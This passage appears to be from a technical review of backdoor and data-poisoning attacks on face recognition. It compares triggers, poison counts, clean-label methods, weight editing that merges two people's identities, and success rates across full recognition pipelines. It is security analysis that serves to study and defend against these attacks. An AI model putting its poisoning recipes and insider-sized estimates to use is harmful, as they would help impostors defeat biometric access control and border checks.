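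The backdoors also worked on poor-quality images. When Wenger and colleagues blurred the test pictures, compressed them or added noise, the sunglasses and bandana still triggered the backdoors, even where the network had begun to misidentify people who weren't wearing them. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* describe a test on video filmed in a new setting with a different phone, in which the bandana worked 95% of the time.

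The main weakness of the design is that the same ten people appear in the poisoned photographs and in the tests, including the video. The experiment therefore shows that people photographed for the poison can pass as the target, but not that a stranger can. Chen and colleagues did test that case, by leaving one friend out of the training data.

### A quarter of the data, or about 140 photographs

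Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to poison 15% to 25% of the training data. This seems to contradict the 2017 result of about 50 images in 600,000, since the rates differ more than a thousandfold. But the clean training set was tiny. Eighty percent of 535 photographs is 428, and the poison count follows from the rate:

- At 15%: 428 × 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 76 poisoned photographs
- At 25%: 428 × 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 143 poisoned photographs

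These figures are calculated, since the paper doesn't give them, and are about 1.3 to 2.5 times Chen and colleagues' 57 poisoned photographs. Adding 57 poisoned photographs to Wenger and colleagues' data would have meant a rate of 12%, so the high rates mostly reflect how few clean photographs Wenger and colleagues had. The poison also made up a high share of the target's class, roughly 64% to 77%, with about 43 clean photographs of each person.

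Two further experiments added many more people to the clean data. The first used photographs of 75 people, ten volunteers and 65 public figures from PubFig. The attacker controlled only the volunteers' photographs, poisoned a quarter of them, and targeted one of the public figures. The sunglasses succeeded 100% of the time, the bandana 98%, the two tattoos 97% and 99%, the dots 85% and the white tape 68%. In the second experiment, with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%. The extra photographs of other people don't seem to have weakened these two triggers much, although Wenger and colleagues also retrained more layers for the larger test and don't give the poison counts.

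### Why the earrings failed

The earrings were about as small as the tattoos, so size is an unlikely explanation. Wenger and colleagues first computed class activation maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that contribute most to a network's answer. In a network trained with the earring trigger, the maps highlighted facial features whether or not the person wore earrings.

They then pasted the earring into the photographs at different angles and distances from the centre of the face, and trained three networks for each position. The attack succeeded less often as the earring moved outwards. Finally, they put the earring in the middle of the face and moved the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck.

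| Object | VGG16, on / off the face | ResNet50, on / off the face | DenseNet, on / off the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% / 69% | 98% / 58% | 100% / 86% |
| Bandana | 98% / 72% | 99% / 88% | 98% / 95% |
| Sunglasses | 99% / 81% | 100% / 73% | 95% / 100% |

Position clearly matters on the first two networks. On DenseNet, the sunglasses worked better at the neck, but clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%, and for the bandana it fell from 94% to 64%. Wenger and colleagues found that networks with off-face triggers often mistook people without the trigger for the target. They think these networks make little use of the trigger and instead link the target label to facial features of the people in the poisoned photographs. If so, some of the apparent successes on DenseNet are people the network would have misidentified without the trigger.

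The result may depend on retraining only the last layers. The earlier layers had learned from celebrity faces, where the edge of the picture does little to distinguish one person from another. A network trained from scratch might learn an off-face trigger more easily, as Gu and colleagues' digit classifiers learned a one-pixel trigger in the corner of the image.

### How much the trigger can change

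In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) measured how far a trigger can differ from the one used in training and still work. They used a face classifier for 2,622 celebrities that other researchers had already backdoored, with a computed square pattern as the trigger. They altered the square, then blended it into photographs of the celebrities. The unaltered square succeeded 89% of the time.

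Moving, rotating, shrinking or partly covering the square reduced the attack's success rate the most. Shrinking it reduced success much more than enlarging it, and covering its inner or upper-left part reduced success more than covering the same area elsewhere. Sharpening had almost no effect, and JPEG compression changed the success rate by at most about one percentage point in nearly all cases. The success rate stayed at or above 50% under every change that was too slight for a person to see.

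For the physical test, Pasquini and Böhme printed the square and mounted it on a rigid board. Eight volunteers, none of them known to the network, held it up beside their faces in front of a webcam. The printed square activated the backdoor about as often as a digital one in the same position, though a red frame on the screen helped the volunteers by showing them where to hold it. The network's confidence scores were generally lower with the printed square, so a system that rejects low-confidence matches might stop some of these attempts.

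They found that the digital square worked better in pictures where it didn't overlap the face, which appears to conflict with the earring result. But the faces in those pictures were small, and the original network, without a backdoor, identified only 54% of them. The backdoored network assigned 32% of them to the target with no trigger present, which probably accounts for at least part of the difference. Moving the square towards the centre of the picture raised its success rate, which is consistent with the earring result.

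An attacker can prepare for such changes by varying the trigger during training. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) found that most existing attacks were vulnerable to changes in the trigger, and proposed transforming the poisoned images to fix this. Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, applied this idea to people wearing accessories. They used 100 training photographs of each of 100 people from the YouTube data, and poisoned 0.5% of them, or about 50 images. On each training pass, every poisoned image had a 50% chance of a random change in angle, distance, rotation, brightness and noise.

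Under difficult conditions, the attack succeeded 82% of the time with these changes and less than 11% without them. Under easy conditions, it succeeded up to 100% of the time. Xue and colleagues criticise Wenger and colleagues for testing only people who face the camera at a suitable distance, in pictures very similar to the poisoned ones. The drop to below 11% suggests that this limitation matters a great deal.

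The paper describes an attacker who only contributes data, but the attack makes new random changes on every training pass, which requires control of the training program. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. An insider without that control could submit photographs taken from many angles, which might take more than 50, or hope that the developers' routine augmentation has a similar effect. Wenger and colleagues trained with such augmentation, using flips, small shifts and rotations of up to 30 degrees.

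### Poisoned photographs with the right name

All these attacks use photographs with visibly wrong labels. Dao, Le and colleagues tried to avoid such labels in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024). Their face data contains 21,238 photographs of ten volunteers, of which 3,344 are clean, 9,790 show one of seven accessories, and 8,104 are used to test whether the backdoor activates by accident. Dao, Doan and Wong presented a much revised version with new experiments, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, at the AAAI conference in 2026.

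In this attack, a particular person, such as an employee, wears sunglasses to pass as another, such as the chief executive. The 2024 experiments tested the plain clean-label approach, which adds photographs of the target in the sunglasses to the training data, on five pairs of people. It never worked for four of the pairs. For the fifth, it succeeded up to 81.5% of the time, probably because the target already wore similar eyeglasses in some of the clean photographs.

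The most effective method in the 2024 version, gradient matching, leaves the sunglasses out of the training data altogether. The attacker first works out how a network's weights would change if it trained on photographs of the employee in sunglasses, labelled as the chief executive. The attacker then makes small pixel changes to ordinary photographs of the chief executive until training on those would change the weights in nearly the same direction. In symbols, the attacker minimises

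1 − cos(g<sub>poison</sub>, g<sub>trigger</sub>)

where each *g* is the gradient, the direction and size of the weight change, for one of the two sets of photographs. The altered photographs still show the chief executive under the right name.

The sunglasses attack succeeded at least 97.8% of the time for all five pairs when Dao and colleagues altered a tenth of the target's photographs by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. When they halved that limit, the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%. The next table compares the seven accessories at the lower limit for two pairs.

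| Accessory | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 93.7% | 58.5% |
| Fake beard | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Hat | 62.8% | 19.7% |
| Sunglasses | 46.6% | 25.3% |
| Sticker | 0.0% | 65.1% |
| Earrings | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Headband | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Earrings failed again, with different people and a different attack. The sticker was useless for one pair of people and the second-best accessory for the other, so testing an object on a single pair reveals little about how well it works in general. Dao and colleagues think an accessory works best if it hides the features that identify the wearer and resembles something in the target's photographs.

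The 2026 version put the ten volunteers among 90 public figures and compared gradient matching with ordinary dirty-label poisoning. For the sunglasses, the attacker had 30 poisoned photographs, or 0.29% of the training set. When the developers retrained the whole network, dirty-label poisoning, which used real photographs of the employee in sunglasses mislabelled as the target, succeeded 99.5% of the time, and gradient matching succeeded 99.1% of the time. For the fake beard, both methods had a 100% success rate with 26 photographs.

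These rates come from only one pair of people per accessory. Dao and colleagues also tested on all the wearer's photographs with the accessory, including the half they had used to prepare the poison. There were about 140 photographs per person and accessory on average, so removing the 30 poisoned ones would barely change a rate of 99.5%. However, many of the remaining photographs may look much like the poisoned ones. The backdoor also had to work for only one wearer, which is easier than making it work for anybody.

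The clean-label attacker also needs extensive knowledge, including access to the training data and the design of the victim's network. In a test on animal pictures, poison computed for one type of network succeeded at most 2.4% of the time on the other three types. Computing the poison for all four types together raised the success rate to between 37% and 94%.

The dirty-label results can be compared with the earlier ones. The poison counts for the trials by Wenger and colleagues and by Xue and colleagues are calculated, as are all the target-class shares.

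| Trial | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Target-class share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, pasted sunglasses | 57 | 0.0095% | about 11% | around 90% |
| Wenger and colleagues, six objects, VGG16 | about 143 | 25% | about 77% | 98–100% |
| Xue and colleagues, difficult conditions | about 50 | 0.5% | about 33% | 82% |
| Dao and colleagues (2026), sunglasses, one wearer | 30 | 0.29% | about 9% | 99.5% |

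The number of poisoned photographs varies less than fivefold across the trials, even though the poisoning rate varies more than 2,500-fold. Attacks with real objects don't seem to need thousands of poisoned photographs, at least when the people wearing the objects in the test also appear in the training data. None of the trials was designed to find the minimum number, and every network except Chen and colleagues' had already been trained to process images before it was poisoned.

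### Pasted glasses and real glasses

An attacker could save effort by pasting a picture of the glasses onto existing clean photographs. Wenger and colleagues did this with their sunglasses and bandana, which they photographed against a blank background and cut out. Networks trained on these pictures responded to the real objects about as often as to the pasted ones.

Dao and colleagues got much worse results in 2026. With 30 poisoned images that had sunglasses pasted on, real sunglasses triggered the backdoor 72.7% of the time when the developers retrained only the last layer, and 17.3% when they retrained the whole network. Thirty photographs of people wearing real sunglasses had given more than 99% in both cases. For the fake beard, pasted images gave 85.7% and 59.5%, respectively.

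The number of poisoned images may explain the disagreement. Wenger and colleagues tried poisoning rates up to 40%, or about 285 images by the earlier calculation, and retrained only the last two layers. Dao and colleagues suggest that a network given a few identical pasted patterns memorises them instead of learning to recognise the object under other conditions. Retraining the whole network gives it more freedom to memorise. Chen and colleagues generally needed real photographs as well as edited ones, which also fits this explanation. Counts from experiments with pasted triggers may therefore underestimate what an attacker needs at a real door.

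### Setting off the backdoor by accident

Someone might accidentally trigger a backdoor by wearing an object that resembles the trigger. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. If the system were used in an office, people would soon notice these accidental activations.

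The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean, correctly labelled photographs, from which the network learned that glasses in general don't indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. This may also be why other glasses never activated the backdoor in Chen and colleagues' tests, as their 1,283 people presumably included many who wore glasses.

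An attacker can reduce accidental activations by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. Photographs of five other bandanas greatly reduced these activations but didn't eliminate them, and the attacker has to slip in more images to use this method.

Dao and colleagues' 2024 attack had a similar problem. Objects resembling the fake beard activated its backdoor 50.8% of the time when the intended person wore them, compared with 0.7% for objects resembling the sunglasses. Other people wearing the actual sunglasses passed as the target 13.9% of the time. Adding a term to the attacker's calculation to penalise such cases reduced this to 2.5%.

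### Makeup and facial expressions

*FaceHack*, a 2020 paper, notes that automated immigration systems ask travellers to remove hats and glasses but rarely tell them what facial expression to make. It therefore explores smiling, arched eyebrows, a slightly open mouth and narrowed eyes as triggers. However, people who smile for ordinary reasons could activate the backdoor by accident. Sun, Jing and colleagues, who propose makeup as a trigger instead, write that the *FaceHack* attack was not significantly effective.

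*MakeupAttack* (2024) uses software to transfer the makeup in a reference photograph onto other faces. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on average 96.0% of the time on 62 people from PubFig and 99.8% on 270 people from VGGFace2, a larger collection, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

This experiment was digital. Software added the makeup to the test images too, so nobody had to reproduce the style with real cosmetics under real light. The 10 percent poisoning rate is high. If all the selected photographs went into training, it means about 450 poisoned images for PubFig, more than six times the 72 photographs of each person. The attacker also queries the network repeatedly during training and updates the poisoned images in response, which an insider who submits photographs once can't do.

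Among other triggers tested on PubFig at the same 10% rate, a conspicuous patch and a blended picture both succeeded 100% of the time, while a subtle warping of the image averaged 23.6%. On the larger VGGFace2 set, the warping reached 99.9%. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures on PubFig to the small amount of data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* reports that making a trigger harder to see often makes it less able to survive physical changes. Subtle makeup could have this problem in front of a real camera.

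### Objects that can be anywhere in the picture

Glasses always sit in the same place on a face, so in 2026 Dao and colleagues tested triggers without a fixed position. They photographed cats with a tennis ball or a phone somewhere in the picture and tried to make a classifier of 46 animal species misidentify them. When the whole network could be retrained, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time with 27 mislabelled photographs containing the tennis ball, and 56.4% with 30 containing the phone. Gradient matching did slightly better, at 75.3% and 61.5%. Pasted phones worked only 1.2% of the time.

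Success also depended strongly on the number of poisoned images. In a separate series with the tennis ball, gradient matching succeeded 16.5% of the time with 2.5% of the target class poisoned (about 7 images), 64.6% with 10% (about 27) and 93.2% with 30% (about 81). The 2024 version of the attack succeeded only 10% to 36% of the time with the ball when 10% of the target class was poisoned, even with the larger pixel changes.

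Wenger and colleagues had more success with a yellow smiley sticker on nine kinds of household object. Attack success and clean accuracy both levelled off at around 90% once the poisoning rate exceeded 5%. With 120 clean images per class, a 5% rate means about 45 poisoned photographs if they set aside a fifth of the clean images for testing, or about 57 if they did not.

Recent work on object detectors, which locate things in a picture as well as naming them, has faced the same variation. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a real mug as the trigger. A patch trigger trained in a fixed position also worked at neighbouring positions, but the attack needed training with the mug at many positions, sizes and fields of view to work anywhere in the image. *BadCLIP++* (2026) tests printed stickers on more than ten kinds of fruit, household goods and packaging. It notes that ordinary printers slightly alter a trigger's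 colours, edges and dimensions before a camera captures it.

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew a heart on traffic signs in fluorescent ink that stays invisible until someone shines an ultraviolet lamp on it. They report that it worked in physical tests on sign detectors and on models that combine vision and language. The ink avoids one problem with ordinary stickers, which affect every passing car until someone removes them. Their attacker controls the whole training process and then publishes the model, so the trial doesn't help estimate how few poisoned images a data contributor would need.

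### Very few people

Wenger et al. and Dao et al. each photographed ten volunteers, Pasquini and Böhme eight, and Chen et al. five. Taking thousands of photographs doesn't make up for having so few people, because photographs of the same person are not independent tests of whether the trigger works on people in general. A backdoor that worked on all of ten randomly chosen people could still fail on up to 26% of the population, at 95% confidence. The upper limit is 31% for eight people and 45% for five.

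The volunteers weren't randomly chosen. Six of Wenger and colleagues' ten volunteers were white and one was Black. Dao and colleagues' volunteers were all Asian, and nine were men. The margins of error in Wenger and colleagues' main results, often one or two percentage points, measure how much success varied with the choice of target, not how much it would vary with a new group of wearers.

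## Attacks on systems that compare faces instead of classifying them

A system that compares faces doesn't output names, so an attacker can't target the manager's label, as the attacker does in Chen and colleagues' door example. Instead, the attacker has to change the embeddings the system produces for faces with the trigger.

### A small distance instead of a label

*Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with photographs of the actors Rowan Atkinson and Bruce Lee. The example system treats two photographs as showing the same person if the distance between their embeddings is below 0.25. The network has a backdoor triggered by a checkerboard pattern.

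| Stored photograph | Atkinson at the camera | Lee at the camera | Lee with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| Lee | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

Without the trigger, the system gets all four comparisons right. The checkerboard moves Lee's embedding to within 0.19 of Atkinson's, so the system accepts Lee as Atkinson. His embedding is then 0.87 away from his own stored one, so the system no longer recognizes him as Lee. In a clean network, the checkerboard would hardly change the distances.

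Developers do use names to train the network. Unnervik's doctoral thesis, *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (2024), describes a common method, ArcFace, which gives the network a classification layer with one output per person during training. The developers then remove this layer, so a false label in the training data can still have an effect afterwards, but only through the positions of the embeddings.

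A backdoor that works in a classifier can fail in a matcher, even if the target person is in the training data. A classifier picks the closest person on its list, however far away that person is. Suppose a network places three people at 0°, 120° and 240° on a circle, and a triggered face lands at 50°. The classifier identifies it as the person at 0°, because the next closest person is 70° away. A matcher that measures distance as one minus the cosine of the angle gets 0.36, so it rejects the face if its threshold is 0.25.

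Of the eight earlier face recognition attacks by other groups that Unnervik lists, only one ran entirely on a system that compares embeddings. It projected stripes of light onto faces at enrolment instead of poisoning training data, and its success rate ranged from 16% to 88%.

### Classifier backdoors in a face matcher

Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, tested whether conventional backdoors planted in a classifier still work when its network is used to compare faces. Their classifiers distinguished 5 to 100 people. They tried four face recognition models (FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace) and five triggers: a mask, a hat, a red square, digital sunglasses and physical sunglasses.

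The table shows some results on WebFace, a collection of face images from the web, for two models trained on 100 people. The false match rate was 1 in 1,000. For clean faces, an error means the system failed to match two photographs of the same person. For triggered faces, it means the system failed to match the face to the target.

| Trigger | ArcFace, clean error | ArcFace, trigger error | MagFace, clean error | MagFace, trigger error |
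|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital sunglasses | 57.2% | 22.6% | 83.4% | 94.6% |
| Physical sunglasses | 51.2% | 53.5% | 53.3% | 81.5% |
| Hat | 52.3% | 27.0% | 56.4% | 75.5% |
| Red square | 65.6% | 34.8% | 87.6% | 99.1% |

On MagFace, the attack failed at least three-quarters of the time with every trigger. With the digital sunglasses, it failed 90.0% of the time on FaceNet and 93.3% on QMagFace. On ArcFace, the triggered face matched the target between 46% and 77% of the time. However, the same networks failed to recognise more than half of the clean faces, so nobody would install them and the backdoor would be of little use to an attacker.

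Poisoned labels may still work on a matcher despite these failures. A network trained to tell only 100 people apart is a poor extractor even without poison, since developers normally train extractors on many thousands of people. With ArcFace and the digital sunglasses, the clean error fell from 96.4% for 5 training identities to 57.2% for 100, and the trigger error fell from 85.3% to 22.6%. Both might have kept falling with more identities.

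Voth and colleagues instead changed the training objective, with a method they call Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. It grew out of a bachelor's thesis by Dane (2023), *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, which describes a two-part loss function. One part keeps the network's behaviour normal without the trigger, and the other trains the malicious behaviour when the trigger is present. Dane reports that the method is highly effective on systems that compare faces.

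This is an all-to-one attack, so an accomplice has to enrol wearing the trigger. The attacker has to control both the loss function and the data, so the method suits a dishonest model supplier but not an employee who can only add photographs. Le Roux and colleagues later found that data poisoning alone is enough for an all-to-one backdoor in modern extractors.

### One impostor and one victim

The Atkinson and Lee example is a one-to-one backdoor, in which a specific impostor wears the trigger to pass as a specific victim. The victim enrols normally, so the attack needs no accomplice.

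Unnervik and colleagues planted such backdoors in FaceNet, which they trained with the ArcFace loss on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of almost 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people. For each network, they picked an impostor and a victim at random, copied the impostor's training photographs, added the trigger to the copies and relabelled them as the victim. They left the impostor's original photographs under the correct name, so the network had to learn to identify the impostor correctly without the trigger and as the victim with it.

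The thesis gives the poisoning rate only as below 1%, but the size of the data set allows a closer estimate. The data set has an average of about 47 photographs per person, and 70% of the collection was used for training. An average impostor would therefore supply about 33 of the roughly 350,000 training images, a poisoning rate of about 0.01%, which is almost the same as in Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack. If the victim also had an average number of photographs, half of the images in the victim's class would be poisoned.

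The researchers also weighted each image by one divided by the number of images in its class, including the poisoned ones. The poison's influence then depends on its share of the victim's class, as it does when the same number of images is drawn from each class. Developers who balance their data this way would unknowingly give an insider's images the same weight.

The size of the trigger made a large difference:

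| Measure | Large checkerboard on the cheek | Small square in the centre of the face |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 98.74% | 39.35% |
| Accuracy on all clean faces | 84.39% | 84.38% |
| Accuracy on the impostor without the trigger | 92.51% | 90.76% |
| Accuracy on the victim | 88.99% | 83.46% |

A network without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of about 86%. For the small square, the success rate averaged 39% across networks, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. That is close to the largest spread possible with that mean, so most networks probably learned the backdoor either almost completely or hardly at all. Unnervik and colleagues explain that a small trigger requires the network to give the same person two very different embeddings when the picture changes only slightly. They extended training from about 100 passes through the data to as many as 500 to get enough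 networks with a working small trigger.

These success rates measure how often the network's classification layer classified new photographs of the impostor with the trigger as the victim. The researchers then removed that layer and used the embeddings to test a defence called model pairing. Plots of the embeddings showed that some backdoored networks placed faces with the trigger among the victim's and others did not, even though the researchers had discarded networks with success rates below 80%. A high success rate in classification therefore doesn't guarantee that the impostor would get past a distance threshold.

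The method also needs both people to be in the training data. If a company buys a finished extractor and enrols its staff afterwards, the attacker cannot choose one of them as the victim. The attack becomes more plausible if the company retrains the extractor on photographs of its own employees.

None of the four measures covers the case where someone other than the impostor wears the trigger. The training data contains no correctly labelled photographs of other people wearing it, so the network is not directly trained to ignore the trigger on their faces. The backdoor could therefore be less specific than the name "one-to-one" suggests.

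### A face that matches everyone

*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes a more ambitious attack, in which the attacker can impersonate any enrolled person. The attacker claims that person's identity, for instance by entering their PIN, and the system accepts the attacker's face. This also works for people who enrol normally after the attacker has planted the backdoor, so the attacker needs no accomplice. The trigger is the attacker's own face, without glasses or stickers.

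The target was a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and runs each through a copy of the same feature extractor. For every one of the 1,792 numbers in the two feature vectors, it computes the absolute difference:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = |φ<sub>i</sub>(X) − φ<sub>i</sub>(Y)|

where X and Y are the photographs and φ is the extractor. Two further layers, which also learn from the training data, turn these differences into a probability that both photographs show the same person. The system accepts the match if the probability is above 0.5.

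Guo and colleagues trained the network on more than 20 million pairs of photographs of 8,077 people from VGGFace2. Half the pairs showed the same person and half showed different people. To plant the backdoor, they took a random 1%, 2% or 3% of the pairs, replaced one photograph in each with one of ten pictures of the attacker, and labelled the pair "same person". At the 1% rate, the ten pictures appeared in about 200,000 pairs, or roughly 20,000 pairs each, so the number of pictures is a poor measure of how much poisoned data the network received.

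Each of the three researchers played the attacker in turn. They tested with three new photographs per person, taken with different cameras and in different light, poses and places. They compared each photograph with one face of each of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of people who were not in the training data. The ranges in the table cover results across attackers and, for single attempts, across photographs.

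| Poisoned pairs | Success with one attempt | Success with three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6–1.8% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1% | 56.1–79.3% | 83.8–86.2% |
| 2% | 81.8–97.3% | 94.7–98.7% |
| 3% | 85.1–98.2% | 98.9–99.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only slightly, from 94.5% for the clean network to between 93.1% and 94.4%. The least successful photograph showed one attacker from the side, while most of that person's training pictures were frontal. Further attempts helped less than they would have if failures were independent. For the first attacker, independent attempts at the 1% rate would have succeeded 98% of the time, but the actual figure was 83.8%. Evidently, all three photographs failed against some enrolled faces.

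Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the entire training process. An insider who only contributes photographs labeled with names would find the attack much harder. If the training program uses those names to build its pairs, the attacker's face would have to appear under many different people's names to produce enough false "same person" pairs.

The attack also depends on the design of the network. The researchers started from an existing extractor and left it unchanged, so the backdoor is entirely in the two layers that evaluate the differences. Most modern matchers instead apply a fixed distance formula, which an attacker can't train to make an exception for one face. The tested network was also less accurate than the best systems of its time, which exceeded 99% on common benchmarks.

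With a fixed formula, geometry limits how many people a single face can match. Training spreads people's embeddings out so that any two are roughly perpendicular. Suppose a match requires a cosine similarity of at least *s*, and *k* enrolled people have exactly perpendicular embeddings. The squares of one face's similarities to all of them can add up to at most 1, so the number it can match is limited by

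k ≤ 1/s²

A face can match only one person at *s* = 0.75 (a distance threshold of 0.25), and 11 at a looser *s* = 0.3. Real embeddings are not exactly perpendicular, so the true limit is somewhat higher. But for one face to match a thousand employees, the backdoor would also have to move the employees' ordinary embeddings, which would make the employees match each other. This limit may be why master face attacks stayed weak on the modern extractors that Le Roux and colleagues tested, with success rates of at most 15.2%.

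### Editing the weights without poisoned images

An attacker who can edit a finished model's weights can make two chosen people match without any training. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) did this in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* by changing only the last layer of FaceNet. The attacker needs some photographs of the two people, but no training data and no knowledge of who will enrol. Neither person has to wear a trigger or enrol in an unusual way.

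The method averages each person's embeddings to get two directions, *v*₁ and *v*₂, and then removes the difference between them from every embedding. If *d* = *v*₁ − *v*₂, an embedding *e* becomes

e′ = e − [(e·d)/(d·d)]·d

In a three-dimensional example, person A is at (1, 0, 0), person B at (0, 1, 0) and person C at (0, 0, 1). All three are perpendicular, so nobody matches. The difference between A and B is (1, −1, 0). Removing that direction from every embedding moves both A and B to (½, ½, 0) and leaves C where it was. A and B now match, and C is still perpendicular to both.

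FaceNet's embeddings have 512 dimensions, so removing one hardly affects anyone other than the target. This removal and the network's last layer are both linear, so the attacker can combine them into one new weight matrix of the same size. The edited model runs exactly as before, and the attacker can publish it as a fine-tuned version of the original.

Real photographs of one person have slightly different embeddings. The operation roughly doubles the squared distances between photographs of the same person in A and B's merged cluster, which can push some pairs past the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues correct for this by stretching the embedding space by a factor of about 1.4 in the direction of the merged cluster. A larger factor would make A and B match more reliably but distort other people's embeddings more.

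Zehavi and colleagues edited a face recognition network's weights to merge Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, after which the network matched photographs of the two actors as the same person 98.47% of the time. In a broader test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, merged pairs matched 94.82% of the time on average. They compare this with about 37% for an earlier attack that also edited weights. In most of their experiments, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05 percentage points.

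The same kind of edit can also stop the network from recognising a chosen person. Removing the direction of that person's average embedding scatters the embeddings of their photographs, so the photographs no longer match each other. In tests on ten celebrities, one at a time, two photographs of the same celebrity failed to match between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. Applying all ten edits to one model lowered the attack's success rate for each celebrity by at most 1.01 percentage points. Several attackers could therefore edit the same public model one after another without knowing about each other.

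A merged pair works in both directions, so the victim can also pass as the impostor. The attack lets one person use another's passport at an automated border gate, even if staff make travellers remove hats and glasses. Unlike a trigger, it can't be passed on to someone else, and each new pair of people requires another edit to the model.

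## Tests of a complete face recognition pipeline

A trigger has to get past the detector, the alignment step and the antispoofing check before it reaches the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues measured how often this happens in 20 pipelines, built by combining two detectors, two antispoofing networks and five extractors. They poisoned only one network at a time.

They tested 15 attack cases, each pairing a goal with a trigger. In ten of them, the researchers digitally added one of two triggers to photographs. The *patch* is a small square of random colours in the bottom right corner of the face, and the *wave* is a faint striped pattern over the whole face. One case needs no poisoned network, because the accomplice enrols in a computed mask.

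### Attacks on each network

The face detector in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) makes 16,800 predictions about each picture. Each prediction has 15 numbers: four for a box around a possible face, one for the confidence that it is a face, and ten for the positions of landmarks (the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth). An attacker can corrupt the boxes or the landmarks.

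In a face generation attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training pictures and marks it as a face, so the detector learns to find a face wherever the trigger appears. In a landmark shift attack, the attacker puts the trigger on real faces and rotates their landmarks by 30 degrees in the annotations. The alignment step then uses the wrong landmarks and passes on a tilted face.

With 10% of the training pictures poisoned for the patch and 5% for the wave, face generation succeeded between 76.6% and 99.3% of the time. Landmark shift counted as successful when the predicted landmarks were closer to the rotated positions than to the correct ones. It succeeded between 87.3% and 99.6% of the time on seven of the eight detectors. The eighth, trained with a fainter wave, detected ordinary faces normally, but the attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

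Le Roux and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training data to make two antispoofing networks accept spoofs containing a trigger as live. They tried four triggers on each network. All eight backdoors succeeded at least 99.9% of the time and had little effect on the networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures.

For the all-to-one attack on the extractor, they picked a random person in the training data, added the trigger to 5% of all training images and relabelled those images as that person. Different people with the same trigger then matched each other 100% of the time on all five extractors. This worked without the altered training objective that Voth and colleagues had used. The clean-label version was much less reliable. Its success rate stayed below 14% with the patch, and with the wave it ranged from 6% to 84%, depending on the extractor and the test set.

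In their master face attacks, Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on random faces and shuffled the labels, hoping the extractor would place triggered faces close to everybody's. The attacks succeeded at most 15.2% of the time, and did best on extractors that had trained badly. Triggered faces instead matched each other between 95.5% and 100% of the time. Shuffled labels give the extractor no information about who is wearing the trigger, so it probably maps all triggered faces to one place that isn't close to any particular person's face.

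### From three success rates to one

To combine the stages, Le Roux and colleagues define a survival rate:

survival rate = detection rate × antispoofing pass rate × false match rate

The detection rate is the detector's average precision on triggered faces. The pass rate is the share of detected faces that the antispoofing network classifies as live. The false match rate is measured on pairs of different people whose triggered faces have passed detection and antispoofing. The test set has eight live and eight spoofed pictures of each of 256 people, which gives about two million pairs of different people among the live pictures and about as many among the spoofed ones.

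For an all-to-one backdoor in the extractor MobileFaceNet, the results were:

- Wave: 0.942 × 0.794 × 0.953 ≈ 71%
- Patch: 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 ≈ 20%

Both backdoors had succeeded 100% of the time on the extractor alone. The next table compares the two measures for several attacks on the same pipeline, using the more opaque version of each detector trigger.

| Poisoned network and goal | Trigger | Success in isolation | Survival rate |
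|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, face generation | Patch | 99.0% | 32.5% |
| Detector, face generation | Wave | 92.8% | 71.8% |
| Detector, landmark shift | Patch | 99.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector, landmark shift | Wave | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Antispoofing, spoof to live | Glasses | 100% | 52.5% |
| Antispoofing, spoof to live | Patch | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Antispoofing, spoof to live | Wave | 100% | 82.5% |
| Antispoofing, spoof to live | Computed pattern | 100% | 0.2% |
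| Extractor, all-to-one | Patch | 100% | 19.8% |
| Extractor, all-to-one | Wave | 100% | 71.3% |

An attack's success on an isolated network is a poor guide to its success in the pipeline. The computed pattern fooled the antispoofing network every time in isolation, but only 7.0% of the spoofed faces carrying it passed the same network in the pipeline. Le Roux and colleagues think alignment damages the pattern.

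The survival rate can overstate the risk at a door because it counts the detector and the antispoofing check only once, although both the accomplice and the impostor have to pass them. Counting them once is reasonable if the accomplice can keep trying at enrolment until the system accepts the trigger. If each person had only one independent attempt, the extractor attack would succeed about 53% of the time with the wave and 4% with the patch.

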